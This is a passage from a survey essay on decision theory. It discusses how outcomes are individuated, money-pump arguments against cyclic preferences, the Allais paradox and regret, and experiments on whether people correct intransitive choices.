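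This rule fits Maurice's case, since he dislikes being a coward. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it differs much from Dreier's rule, since the properties a person desires are his reasons for his preferences. The rule also has the same trouble with Herb, because he wants to avoid the property "sitting beside Volkswagen".

We could try to exclude Herb by banning properties that consist only in what an option is offered alongside. Filipović answers with a second version of Herb, who thinks Italian cars do worse than German ones when the two are compared, because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Being Italian is an ordinary property of Fiat, so the ban doesn't apply. But this Herb is making a bad prediction about share prices. Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgment, so a Humean can criticise this Herb's beliefs without any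 rule about outcomes.

Mamou proposes that the description of a decision must include everything the chooser cares about before anyone applies the theory. A textbook that lists only sums of money as the outcomes of bets on a ball's colour assumes that the gambler takes no pleasure in the colours themselves. Maurice may describe staying home as one outcome or as two, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete. If the description that counts it as one outcome is complete, he is irrational.

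Mamou argues that advice based on a description that leaves out something important would be worthless, and that a person who could always blame the description would never have to admit a mistake. He therefore wants a separate theory of representation to determine which descriptions are acceptable before decision theory is used to check the preferences. On this basis, he replies to Broome that the moderate Humean's claim concerns preferences within a given description, so the freedom to choose between descriptions doesn't make it empty.

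Filipović grants that a person can't then switch descriptions whenever it suits him, but Herb doesn't need to switch. If the pairings matter to him, the complete description has two Fiat outcomes from the start. Mamou's separate theory might exclude them, but his argument would then depend on that theory, which he hasn't yet supplied.

| Rule | May Maurice split "home"? | May Herb split "Fiat", if he minds the pairings? |
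|---|---|---|
| Broome | Yes, if staying there is cowardly | No |
| Dreier | Yes, if his imaginary choices fit | Yes, if his imaginary choices fit |
| Pettit | Yes, because he dislikes cowardice | Yes |
| Mamou | Yes, if he cares about cowardice | Yes, unless a further theory forbids it |

Filipović thinks every rule will face the same dilemma. Under an inner rule, the chooser's own interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how he ranks the outcomes. If he values something differently in two pairings, he has some reason for doing so, and that reason is enough to count it as two outcomes. An outer rule overrides his interests, so it needs a theory of value to determine which of them count. That theory will depend on context, since whether it is cowardly to stay at home varies with the culture. Two people with the same preferences and the same reasons could then differ in rationality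 because they live in different places.

Both parts of the dilemma are real, but they don't trouble everyone equally. Broome argued that rationality involves more than consistency, so he would welcome the need for a theory of value. Schwarz accepts the opposite consequence. He says any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He wants a general account of how goals and beliefs lead to action, whereas economists want to predict what people will buy, and he thinks the two sides mean different things by "utility". The dilemma is most damaging to someone who wants to condemn Herb for violating transitivity without judging what he cares about.

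### Outcomes that can't occur in every state

Finely described outcomes also create a mathematical problem. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the person must rank all possible acts. With four outcomes and two states, there are 4², or 16, acts to rank. Four of these are "constant acts", which give the same outcome in every state.

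Maurice's case shows why the theorem needs so many. His actual choices fix only the order of his four outcomes, and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the earlier table were arbitrary. To measure the distances between them, a theorist would look for the probability p at which Maurice is indifferent between Rome and a gamble that gives "home, having refused Rome" with probability p and "home, having refused the mountains" otherwise. If the utilities were right, this would happen when

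4p + 1(1 − p) = 3,

which gives p = 2/3. But nobody can offer him that gamble as an alternative to Rome. If he takes it, he has refused Rome and not the mountains, so it can't give him the second outcome. In the same way, no act can give "nothing, with disappointment at not winning" in every state, because someone who knows that he will get nothing has no hopes to disappoint.

Filipović notes that constant acts are rarely available in real life, so Savage already relied on imaginary preferences, much as Dreier does. Still, an unlikely combination differs from a contradictory one. We can imagine someone enjoying the pleasures of a sunny picnic during a storm, if only by magic, but we can't imagine someone having refused an option that nobody offered.

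Richard Jeffrey's 1965 decision theory avoids the problem. States, acts and outcomes are all propositions, and the person needs no preferences over arbitrary pairings of them. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the more specific ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. With Maurice's numbers, if he is at home and is equally likely to have refused Rome or the mountains, "home" is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5.

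Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, point out that this flexibility usually prevents a theorist from fully separating what a person believes from what he wants. In Savage's theorem, a person's preferences determine a single set of probabilities and fix the utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. In the corresponding theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which Ethan Bolker proved, different combinations of probability and desirability can usually represent the same preferences. James Joyce later removed the ambiguity by adding the person's judgments of which propositions are more likely, but his approach no longer derives beliefs from preferences alone.

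### The Allais paradox and the appeal to regret

Baccelli and Mongin think the search for individuation rules misses more serious problems. They argue that redescriptions are often incomplete and protect an axiom only by making it irrelevant, and that people who offer them ignore theories decision theorists have already built. Their main example is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. These choices contain no cycle, but philosophers have used the same kind of redescription to explain them away.

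An urn contains 100 numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a reasonable person could take the safe gamble in the first choice, where it guarantees a fortune, and the risky one in the second, where he will probably win nothing either way. No utility function over money allows this. Let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The risky gamble is better in the first choice if

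0.10·u(500) + 0.89 > 1,

and in the second if

0.10·u(500) > 0.11.

Both conditions simplify to u(500) > 1.1, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the safe gamble both times or the risky gamble both times. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on states where they have the same outcome. Within each choice, both gambles have the same outcome for balls 12–100, and without that column the two choices are identical.

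The proposed fix is to relabel one prize. Someone who takes the risky gamble in the first choice and draws ball 11 gets "0, with regret", because he gave up a certain 100 million. In the second choice he gets "0, without regret", because he would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose that u(500) is 1.2 and that a regretful zero is worth −2. The risky gamble in the first choice is then worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, just below the safe gamble's 1. In the second choice it is worth 0.12, just above the safe gamble's 0.11, so he makes the same choices as in Allais's example.

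Baccelli and Mongin object that this counts regret in one cell of the table and ignores it elsewhere. Someone who takes the safe gamble and draws one of balls 1–10 has missed 500 million, which he may also regret. And in the second choice, someone who takes the risky gamble and draws ball 11 has missed 100 million, just as in the first. If we measure regret by the utility he missed on the ball he drew, with u(500) still at 1.2, the full table is:

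| Regret in either choice | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky gamble | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The regrets are the same in both choices, so regret gives no reason to choose differently. A person who wants to keep his greatest possible regret as small as he can will take the safe gamble both times. The regret formula from Loomes and colleagues gives the same verdict. In both choices the safe gamble's advantage is

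0.10·Ψ(100, 500) + 0.01·Ψ(100, 0),

because the other 89 balls contribute nothing. Whichever gamble this favours, it favours it twice.

There is an exception, which Baccelli and Mongin mention. Loomes and Sugden could explain Allais's choices by assuming that a separate draw decides each gamble. Suppose that the gap between 500 and 100 weighs 1, the gap between 100 and 0 weighs 11, and the gap between 500 and 0 weighs 13, which fits regret aversion because 13 is more than 11 + 1. In the first choice the safe gamble wins by 0.01 × 11 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.01. In the second, separate draws make it possible for the risky gamble to pay 500 while the safe one pays nothing, and the risky gamble wins by

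0.089 × 13 + 0.011 × 1 − 0.099 × 11 = 0.079.

Regret can explain the pattern when people think of the gambles as separate draws, but not when they know that one ball will decide both. An experimenter could vary this and see whether the pattern disappears.

Disappointment does better, because it depends on what the same gamble might have paid. The risky gamble pays 139 million on average in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so winning nothing falls further short of expectations in the first. Baccelli and Mongin adapt a theory of David Bell's that subtracts a penalty for this shortfall. They say that it yields Allais's choices if the person judges each gamble by its worst result, but on their own figures it doesn't. In the second choice, the worst shortfall is 11 million for the safe gamble and 50 million for the risky one, so the person would choose the safe gamble again. The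 theory can yield Allais's choices if the person instead weighs all the results by their probabilities. With u(500) at 1.5 and a penalty of 0.01 times the square root of the shortfall in millions, the safe gamble has a value of 1 against 0.983 for the risky one in the first choice, and 0.080 against 0.086 in the second.

This explanation abandons the sure-thing principle for money prizes. What balls 12–100 pay now affects how the person feels about drawing ball 11, which the principle was supposed to rule out. We can restore the principle by including the disappointment in the outcomes, but then the risky gambles no longer have the same outcome on ball 11, and the principle doesn't apply to the two choices. Baccelli and Mongin would accept a redescription only if the principle, applied to the new outcomes, required the second choice given the first. A defence of the principle doesn't need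 that much, since a person can obey a norm that merely permits what he does, but it is a fair demand on anyone who claims to have explained his choice.

Mongin and Baccelli have another argument against treating the two zeros differently, which splits the draw into two stages. The person first has an 11% chance of reaching a second draw, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If he doesn't reach it, he gets 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. These are the original risky gambles, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. If he reaches the second draw and loses, he has missed the 500 million he was hoping for in both choices, and in both the safe gamble would by then have been certain to pay him 100 million. What he would have received by not reaching the second draw no longer matters, so he has no more to regret in one choice than in the other. He might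 still feel worse about having given up a certainty at the outset, but that differs from regret about the ball he drew.

### What might have been

Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson accept that people care about what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017) extends Jeffrey's theory to include desires about such counterfactuals. A person can then assign one value to "I win nothing, and would have been certain of 100 million had I chosen the other gamble" and another to "I win nothing, and would probably have won nothing anyway". The badness of the first outcome needn't equal the badness of winning nothing plus a fixed amount for the missed chance, because the value of each part can depend on the other.

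Someone with these desires can make both of Allais's choices and still maximise desirability, for example with the values used above, −2 for the first kind of zero and 0 for the second. The full table of regrets doesn't undermine this, because the two zeros differ in the chance he gave up, not in the prize he missed on ball 11. The theory also allows for Maurice's preferences. "I stay at home, and could have gone climbing" is an ordinary proposition in this theory, and he needs no preferences over acts that pair it with impossible states.

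Bradley and Stefánsson treat expected utility in its usual form as a special case. It holds only for people who satisfy further conditions, including that what might have been makes no difference to the value of what happens. They argue that rationality doesn't require those conditions, so on their view Savage's axioms aren't rules for everyone. Mongin and Baccelli accept that conclusion but doubt the argument for it. They object that Bradley states his versions of the usual formulas in terms of one particular assignment of probabilities and desirabilities, while in Jeffrey's theory preferences alone don't determine a unique assignment.

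The extended theory doesn't help with Herb's case either. "I own Fiat shares, and could have had Volkswagen" is as legitimate a proposition as Maurice's, and Herb can dislike it to any degree. The theory explains how such a desire combines with others, but it doesn't settle whether he should have it.

### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović would not split outcomes in this way. If Maurice stays at home, the outcome is the same whatever he turned down. His thoughts about cowardice are part of how he evaluates the options, not part of what he gets. History can still make outcomes different. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different outcomes because a person can choose either one whatever the alternative is. But Maurice can choose "home, having refused the mountains" only when the mountains are on offer.

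On this description, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. Filipović considers them reasonable, so he concludes that transitivity isn't required in every domain. It can fail where, as in Maurice's case, some of a person's concerns matter only when certain options are compared. On this view the axiom keeps its ordinary meaning, and an observer can say in advance what would violate it, which is hard if new outcomes can be introduced after the choice.

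Maurice then needs some other way to decide when all three options are available. Filipović suggests considering them one at a time and taking the first acceptable one, a method the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If home, Rome and the mountains are all acceptable, Maurice takes whichever he considers first and doesn't keep switching between them. Filipović also draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges a method of choosing by how accurate and economical it is in a particular environment.

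The proposal leaves open where transitivity applies, and Filipović says this needs more work. It clearly applies to buying shares for profit, because the return on Fiat doesn't depend on what else the broker has to sell. But if Herb also cares which shares are offered together, he too has several concerns, some of which arise only in certain comparisons, and his cycle has the same form as Maurice's. To permit Maurice's cycle and forbid Herb's, we would have to say that cowardice is worth caring about and that being offered alongside Volkswagen isn't, which is the judgment Broome's rule required.

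## Whether being exploited shows incoherence

Philosophers don't agree on a rule for when two outcomes count as the same, so a practical test that avoids the question would be useful. A money pump looks promising because if a dealer can trade someone back to where he began and keep the fees, it may not matter how we describe the outcomes.

### Pumping a man who has a ranking

Filipović applies the money pump to Maurice after splitting "home" into two outcomes. The table uses the utilities from the first section and assumes that each fee lowers Maurice's utility by less than one unit. He starts with a mountaineering trip.

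| Trade | If he refuses | If he accepts | Gain before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mountaineering (2) | Rome (3) | 1 |
| 2 | Rome (3) | Home, having refused Rome (4) | 1 |
| 3 | Home, having refused the mountains (1) | Mountaineering (2) | 1 |

Maurice ends up with the trip he started with, less three fees, although each trade gave him an option he ranked higher than the one he gave up. Home was worth 4 to him until the dealer offered him the mountains, between the second and third trades. The offer made staying home cowardly, so its value fell to 1 before he had answered. This loss of three units equals his total gain from the three trades.

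Broome replies, in a passage Filipović quotes, that this is like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. The dealer changes what Maurice has by making the offer. Being rational can't protect anyone from that, so Maurice's losses are no evidence that he is irrational. The comparison is a little unfair to the dealer, who takes nothing by force. But people with coherent preferences can be made to pay repeatedly in this way, as when a householder pays his neighbour every evening to stop drumming.

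Filipović answers that the dealer has no unfair advantage, because he uses only Maurice's own preferences, which Maurice knows as well as he does. If the point of transitive preferences is to protect people from being traded in circles, they ought to protect Maurice, whose preferences over fine outcomes are transitive. But they protect people only when the outcomes are things a dealer can hand over, such as a ticket to Rome. The dealer can't sell Maurice "home, having refused Rome" as a lasting outcome, because the next offer changes it. Filipović concludes that the money pump argument presupposes coarse, tradable outcomes.

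*The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (2023) reaches a narrower conclusion. It argues that Mamou's proposal, which puts everything the chooser cares about into the description of an outcome, conflicts with using money pumps to justify the axioms. A follower of Hume must then either accept Broome's conclusions or find another justification for the axioms.

Broome and Filipović can both be right. Broome defends Maurice, and the shirt comparison shows that a man can pay at every step without being incoherent. Filipović asks what the money pump can justify, and it can't justify transitivity over outcomes that nobody can trade.

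### What Gustafsson assumes about outcomes

Gustafsson defends a more demanding version of the argument in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The person must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be irrational. The person must also end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

One of Gustafsson's sequences meets both conditions. Suppose the job candidate from the first section holds the contract for the full professorship, and the dean will make him up to three offers, stopping when he accepts one:

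1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Exchange it for the associate professorship.
3. Exchange it for the assistant professorship.

The candidate reasons backwards from the third offer. He would accept it, because he prefers the assistant's salary. The second offer therefore amounts to a choice between associate and assistant, and he would take associate. So the first offer amounts to a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, and he pays the $20. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept the same contract without paying.

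The same sequence doesn't exploit Maurice. Suppose he starts at home, and the dealer offers to let him stay there for a fee, then offers Rome, then the mountains. If Maurice thinks staying home is cowardly whenever the mountains are among the offers, home is worth only 1 to him from the start, and he goes to Rome without paying. If he thinks staying home is cowardly only when he has turned down the mountains, he pays the fee, because the alternative is Rome. But he couldn't have had the same thing for free, because refusing every offer would have meant refusing the mountains and staying home as a coward.

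Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument works only if the relevant outcomes are possible at each point in the sequence. To stop people from escaping every money pump by redescribing the outcomes, he adopts a rule much like Broome's, which treats outcomes as the same if they differ only in ways it would be irrational to care about. Without such a rule, the candidate could say that he dislikes "the full professorship less $20, when I could have kept it for free" and so refuse to pay.

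Gustafsson replies to the candidate that the chance to keep the contract for free is a sunk cost. The candidate knows he won't refuse all three offers, so he has no reason to care about that chance for its own sake. Gustafsson grants that this reply goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, because it restricts what a person may care about. The pump therefore can't replace an individuation rule, since we need one before we can say whether anyone has been pumped.

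Gustafsson also doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do any harm. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to break a rule of rationality in some possible situation, however unlikely. Finding that few people are ever exploited wouldn't count against his argument, though it would matter to anyone who expects exploitation to remove cycles in practice.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

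Most attempts to pump people in the laboratory have used preference reversal, the mismatch between choices and prices that Loomes and colleagues were following up. Lichtenstein and Slovic, two psychologists, studied it in 1971 with pairs such as this:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of $1.50 | $3.85 |

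Many people preferred to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* notes that the opposite pattern is far less common. As with cycles, that imbalance alone doesn't rule out noise as the cause.

Sarah Lichtenstein tried a money pump on one student in an interview after an experiment. The bets were the same apart from being in points, with 100 points for each dollar. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but his latest price for the long shot was 550 points, against 400 for the safe bet. She proposed three trades:

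1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points.
2. He exchanges it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells her the safe bet for 401 points, one more than his price.

He then had no bet and 149 fewer points. He noticed the loss at once, laughed and asked how many times they were going to go through it.

His answers form a cycle if we take his prices literally. He prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 475 points, and 475 points to the safe bet. But his prices may be poor measures of what he wants. He valued the safe bet at 400 points, the most he could win from it, and explained that he couldn't bid any higher. He may have valued the bets one way when choosing and another, inconsistent way when naming a price, which differs from having a stable cycle among three things he compares in the same way.

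### Trading against the reversals

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found four studies that tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result. The experimenters used arbitrage, trades like Lichtenstein's that profit from the gap between a person's choices and the prices they set. The best known of these studies are by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien in 1985 and by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990).

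| Experiment | Before arbitrage | After arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985 | Few reversals | No fewer reversals, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, 1990, at most two transactions | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
| Chu and Chu, 1990, no limit on transactions | 55 reversals | 1 reversal after three transactions |
| Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003 | 33% of choices | Half as many after three rounds, under 5% after nine |

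In the fourth study, by Cherry and Shogren in 2007, only two of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

The 1985 result differs from the others because people lost less per reversal without reversing less often. That could happen if they brought their two prices closer together. For example, Lichtenstein's student would have cut his loss by 39%, from 149 points to about 91, by lowering his price for the long shot from 550 to 492, but he would still have been choosing one bet and pricing the other higher.

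In the other three studies, most people soon stopped giving the answers that had cost them money. Practice may explain part of the change. Arkes and colleagues report that James Cox and David Grether saw reversals fall substantially over five rounds of an auction, although nobody traded against the participants. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money. In a third experiment without arbitrage, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common. It changed people's answers without making them consistent.

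These results count against redescription for most of the people who reversed. If playing the safe bet after giving up the long shot had been a distinct outcome worth paying for, they should have kept paying for it. But someone could also change his answers because he dislikes being exploited, even if he doesn't think they were mistaken.

### Why researchers have found so few victims

Arkes and colleagues also looked for people pumped through a cycle of three or more options. They searched for articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) together with transitivity or intransitivity. None of the 107 articles they found showed a person being continually exploited in this way. They also asked an email list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of any kind of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received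 ten suggestions, and only one was worth a closer look. It involved hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability.

In *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019), Gigerenzer draws on this review to say that there is little evidence linking violations of the axioms to measurable costs. That is accurate, but the 107 articles were the results of a keyword search, not 107 failed attempts to money-pump someone. The four arbitrage studies make up less than 0.4% of the 1,036 articles found in the search for preference reversal. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or they may have found none and failed to get the result published.

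I'd put most of the gap down to lack of measurement.

People did lose at first when experimenters traded against them, but the losses usually shrank once people could see them. Outside the laboratory, a person may never get that feedback. Someone who replaces his car every few years and eventually returns to the model he started with pays a different dealer each time and may never add up the cost. A search for people whom a single trader has continually exploited would miss him.

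Cyclic choices can also be useful. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, when it might starve or be eaten. If its energy reserves are between 15 and 38 units, out of a maximum of 40, the choices that give it the best chance of survival form a cycle. An animal with a strict ranking of the feeding sites would be less likely to survive. So a cycle among coarse options needn't leave the chooser worse off, even when it has a single consistent goal.

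### Paying, stopping and not complaining

Repeated payment is good evidence against noise. The man in the first section who errs one time in ten completes a lap of the pump about one time in twelve, so he would complete two in a row about one time in 150. But someone who pays lap after lap may have cyclic preferences, may be like Maurice, or may not mind losing the money. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it.

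An experimenter could separate the first two by asking, before the third trade, whether the person wants to hear another offer. Maurice is at home with a utility of 4. Once he hears about the mountains, he can get at most 2, minus the fee, so he should be willing to give up as much as two units of utility to avoid hearing the offer, unless he thinks refusing to listen is also cowardly. The stamp collector, who treats each offer as if it were the last, should be glad to hear about a stamp she likes better. The test is less reliable with people who can foresee the whole sequence of trades, because a collector with foresight might also refuse to hear another offer.

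A person who stops paying may have changed his preferences or merely stopped trading. Gustafsson argues that having to change one's preferences to escape a money pump is a reason to think the original ones were irrational. But someone can refuse every further trade and still choose in a cycle whenever the choices are free. To tell which happened, the experimenter has to repeat the original choices after the trading ends. Chu and Chu's participants had changed their answers, since the preference reversals almost disappeared.

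Paying without complaint is the hardest response to interpret. The person may think he got something for his money, he may not care about the money, or he may not have noticed that he is back where he started. The experimenter can't tell which is true from the trades alone, and has to show him the full cycle of trades and ask what he thinks he paid for.

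## Whether people stand by their cycles when shown them

Experimenters can show a person his three choices together, point out that no ranking fits them, and let him change his answers. They don't have to trade against him first. Someone who made a mistake should correct a choice, while someone like Maurice should keep all three.

If someone withdraws a choice after seeing that his choices form a cycle, that is evidence that he wasn't ranking finer outcomes. It doesn't show that the cycle was a slip, because an incoherent chooser's cycle may be stable until he sees it. Keeping the cycle is evidence against a slip, but an incoherent chooser may keep it because he doesn't mind it, so this doesn't show that he has a ranking of finer outcomes.

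### Arguing with people about their choices

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave people choices like Allais's, then showed them arguments for and against what they had chosen. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) report in *When Choices Are Mistakes* that few of these people changed their answers, even after an explanation of how they had violated the axiom. The 1974 study had only 29 participants, and the gambles were hypothetical. But Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that Humphrey and Kruse repeated it under stricter conditions in 2024 and 2025, and that participants again tended to keep their choices.

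Allais's choices contain no cycle, and people may care more about transitivity than about the sure-thing principle. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite experiments from 1968 and 1979 in which people found transitivity convincing and wanted to correct their violations. They add that these studies were small, paid participants little or nothing, and often let the experimenter guide the discussion.

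### Choosing a rule, breaking it and choosing again

Nielsen and Rehbeck designed a more neutral procedure, in which people first say which rules they want to follow. They ran it with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a picture in which coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles with prizes of up to $30. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who had picked A over B and B over C would get A when the choice was between A and C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have their choices set by the rule or to choose for themselves. That decision could determine their pay, so they had a reason to accept a rule only if they were happy with the choices it would produce.

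In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because similar ones had produced violations before. In the third, participants saw every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The revised answers could also determine their pay.

Of the 110 participants, 83% accepted the transitivity rule, and 43% of those then broke it at least once. Accepting a rule didn't make people better at following it. Across all six rules, people who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't accepted it, a difference that chance could explain.

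Participants might also accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each rule with a control that prescribed the opposite choice. The control for transitivity requires a cycle, in that anyone who picks A over B and B over C must pick C over A. Only 11% accepted this control. The table shows what people did when a rule they had accepted conflicted with their choices.

| Response | Transitivity (41 conflicts) | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Rule demanding a cycle (22 conflicts) |
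|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the gambles to fit the rule | 66% | 47% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 13% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 37% | 23% |
| Changed their answers in some other way | 12% | 3% | 27% |

In 27 cases people changed their gambles to fit transitivity, and in two they dropped the rule. Nobody changed a ranking into a cycle to satisfy the control rule, although only about a dozen people had accepted that rule. The average for all six rules would understate how readily these people gave up their cycles, because transitivity did much better than that average.

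Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation of a rule a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices. This definition covers more than noise, since it includes a stable habit that someone gives up on reflection. They don't claim to know what caused the mistakes.

### What the replication tested again

Bayle and colleagues first reanalysed the original data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled the six rules and treated each conflict as independent, even when several came from the same person. Bayle and colleagues accounted for this dependence and tested each rule separately, asking whether people corrected violations of a rule more often than violations of its opposite. They found a clear difference for only two rules, transitivity and the irrelevance of added alternatives. The second is the contraction property that Sen's cake eater violated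 by giving up the medium slice when the large one was gone.

They then ran a preregistered online experiment with 451 people in the United States, but it tested only the rule about added alternatives. They left out transitivity because the comparison requires people who accept the opposite of transitivity and then violate that opposite, and there are too few of them. The finding that people treat violations of transitivity as mistakes therefore still rests on the 41 conflicts from Ohio.

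The new experiment confirmed the original result, but the effect was much weaker. Participants who broke the rule about added alternatives corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the Ohio laboratory, people had corrected 78% of their violations of the rule. The online participants were also less selective about which rules they accepted at the start, with 78% accepting the rule and 51% accepting its opposite. Many of them may not have understood what they were accepting.

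The lack of a clear difference for the other four rules doesn't show that people endorse those violations. One of the four is consistency, the rule that someone who chooses A over B once will always do so. In Ohio, people corrected 79% of their violations of it, the highest rate for any rule. But so few had accepted the opposite rule that it produced only seven conflicts for comparison, and Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result hard to interpret.

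They also suggest why the transitivity violations were easy to correct. In two of the three tests, one gamble was clearly better than the others, with higher average winnings and a lower risk of a poor result. Anyone who passed it over had probably not been paying attention, and would see the error when shown it. Tversky's gambles and those designed to produce regret give people more reason to hesitate, so the 66% correction rate may not apply to them.

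### When the gambles invite regret

Herweg and colleagues, from the universities of Bayreuth, Bonn and Würzburg, used gambles of that kind. They took two sets from the 1991 experiment by Loomes and colleagues and doubled the prizes. One set was:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Middle bet | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Sure thing | €9 | €9 | €9 |

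Someone who wants to avoid large regrets may take the sure thing over the middle bet, the middle bet over the long shot, and the long shot over the sure thing. In the main experiment, 237 people could see which prizes would occur together, so they could tell what they might miss.

Herweg and colleagues also changed the procedure. They left out the control rules, which they thought had made the ordinary rules look better by comparison, and called each rule a "choice assistant". In the last stage, participants reviewed all their decisions, including those that didn't conflict with a rule, and saw both sets of gambles for a rule together.

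A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it throughout, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. By this standard, 69.6% of the clear cases across four rules were intentional, as were 73.2% of those for transitivity alone.

The percentages leave out people whose responses fitted neither description. Converting the published rates into numbers of people gives the following result for transitivity:

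| Final response of those who had violated transitivity | People |
|---|---|
| Rejected the rule and still violated it | 30 |
| Accepted the rule and removed every violation | 11 |
| Anything else | 26 |

The 73.2% is 30 out of 41. Of all 67 people who had violated transitivity, only 45% clearly stood by their choices. Many of the others kept a violation while accepting transitivity as a rule, or removed the violation without accepting the rule.

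The result also depends on including people who had rejected the rule at the start. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to those who had accepted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the share of intentional violations fell below half. They report 43.4% for transitivity and 45.0% for consistency, although they seem to have mixed up some of the figures for the two rules. With either figure, about 21 of the 30 people who stood by their violations had rejected the rule before making any choices.

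Including these people is reasonable, because someone who cares about regret has good cause to reject the rule from the outset. But they could be counted as intentional violators without doing anything in the last stage. A participant counted as having made a mistake only if he pressed a button marked "Make Changes" and corrected it, and someone who was tired or uninterested could leave his answers alone. It is therefore hard to tell who stood by their cycles and who just didn't bother to change them, and 73.2% is probably too high an estimate of how many people would defend their cycles.

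### Asking a rule to choose

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, an earlier version of the same paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) write that people who violate the axioms might want someone else to make rational choices for them if they regard their own choices as mistakes. The earlier version reports the same experiment, so it doesn't add a second group of people who stood by their choices.

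The first stage provides partial evidence, because accepting a choice assistant meant letting it choose. Of the 67 people who later violated transitivity in the main experiment, 44 (66%) had asked the transitivity assistant to choose for them, compared with 69% of those who didn't violate it. So people who chose in cycles were about as willing as anyone else to have a rule choose for them, at least before they knew what the gambles were. Accepting also spared people a decision at the end of the session, which may have attracted those with no strong opinion about transitivity.

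Their response to seeing the conflict is less clear. Another 112 participants saw the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each gamble's prizes and odds but doesn't show which prizes occur together. In the 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues compared the 42 conflicts over transitivity in this group with the 41 from Ohio.

| Response to a conflict over transitivity | Ohio | Bonn |
|---|---|---|
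| Changed the gambles to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 31% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 64% |
| Changed their answers in some other way | 12% | 5% |

The most common response in Bonn was to leave the conflict in place. These people hadn't withdrawn their request for the rule to choose, so they can't be said to have rejected transitivity. The 0% is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 version, in which one in six of the clear transitivity violations in this format were mistakes, meaning that people corrected them. Both figures can be right only if everyone who made a correction had at first rejected the rule.

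The two experiments differed in their gambles, language, wording and revision procedure, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. The gambles are a good candidate, since the Ohio violations included obvious slips. An experimenter could test this by giving each set of gambles to half the participants and keeping everything else the same.

### Revising to please the experimenter

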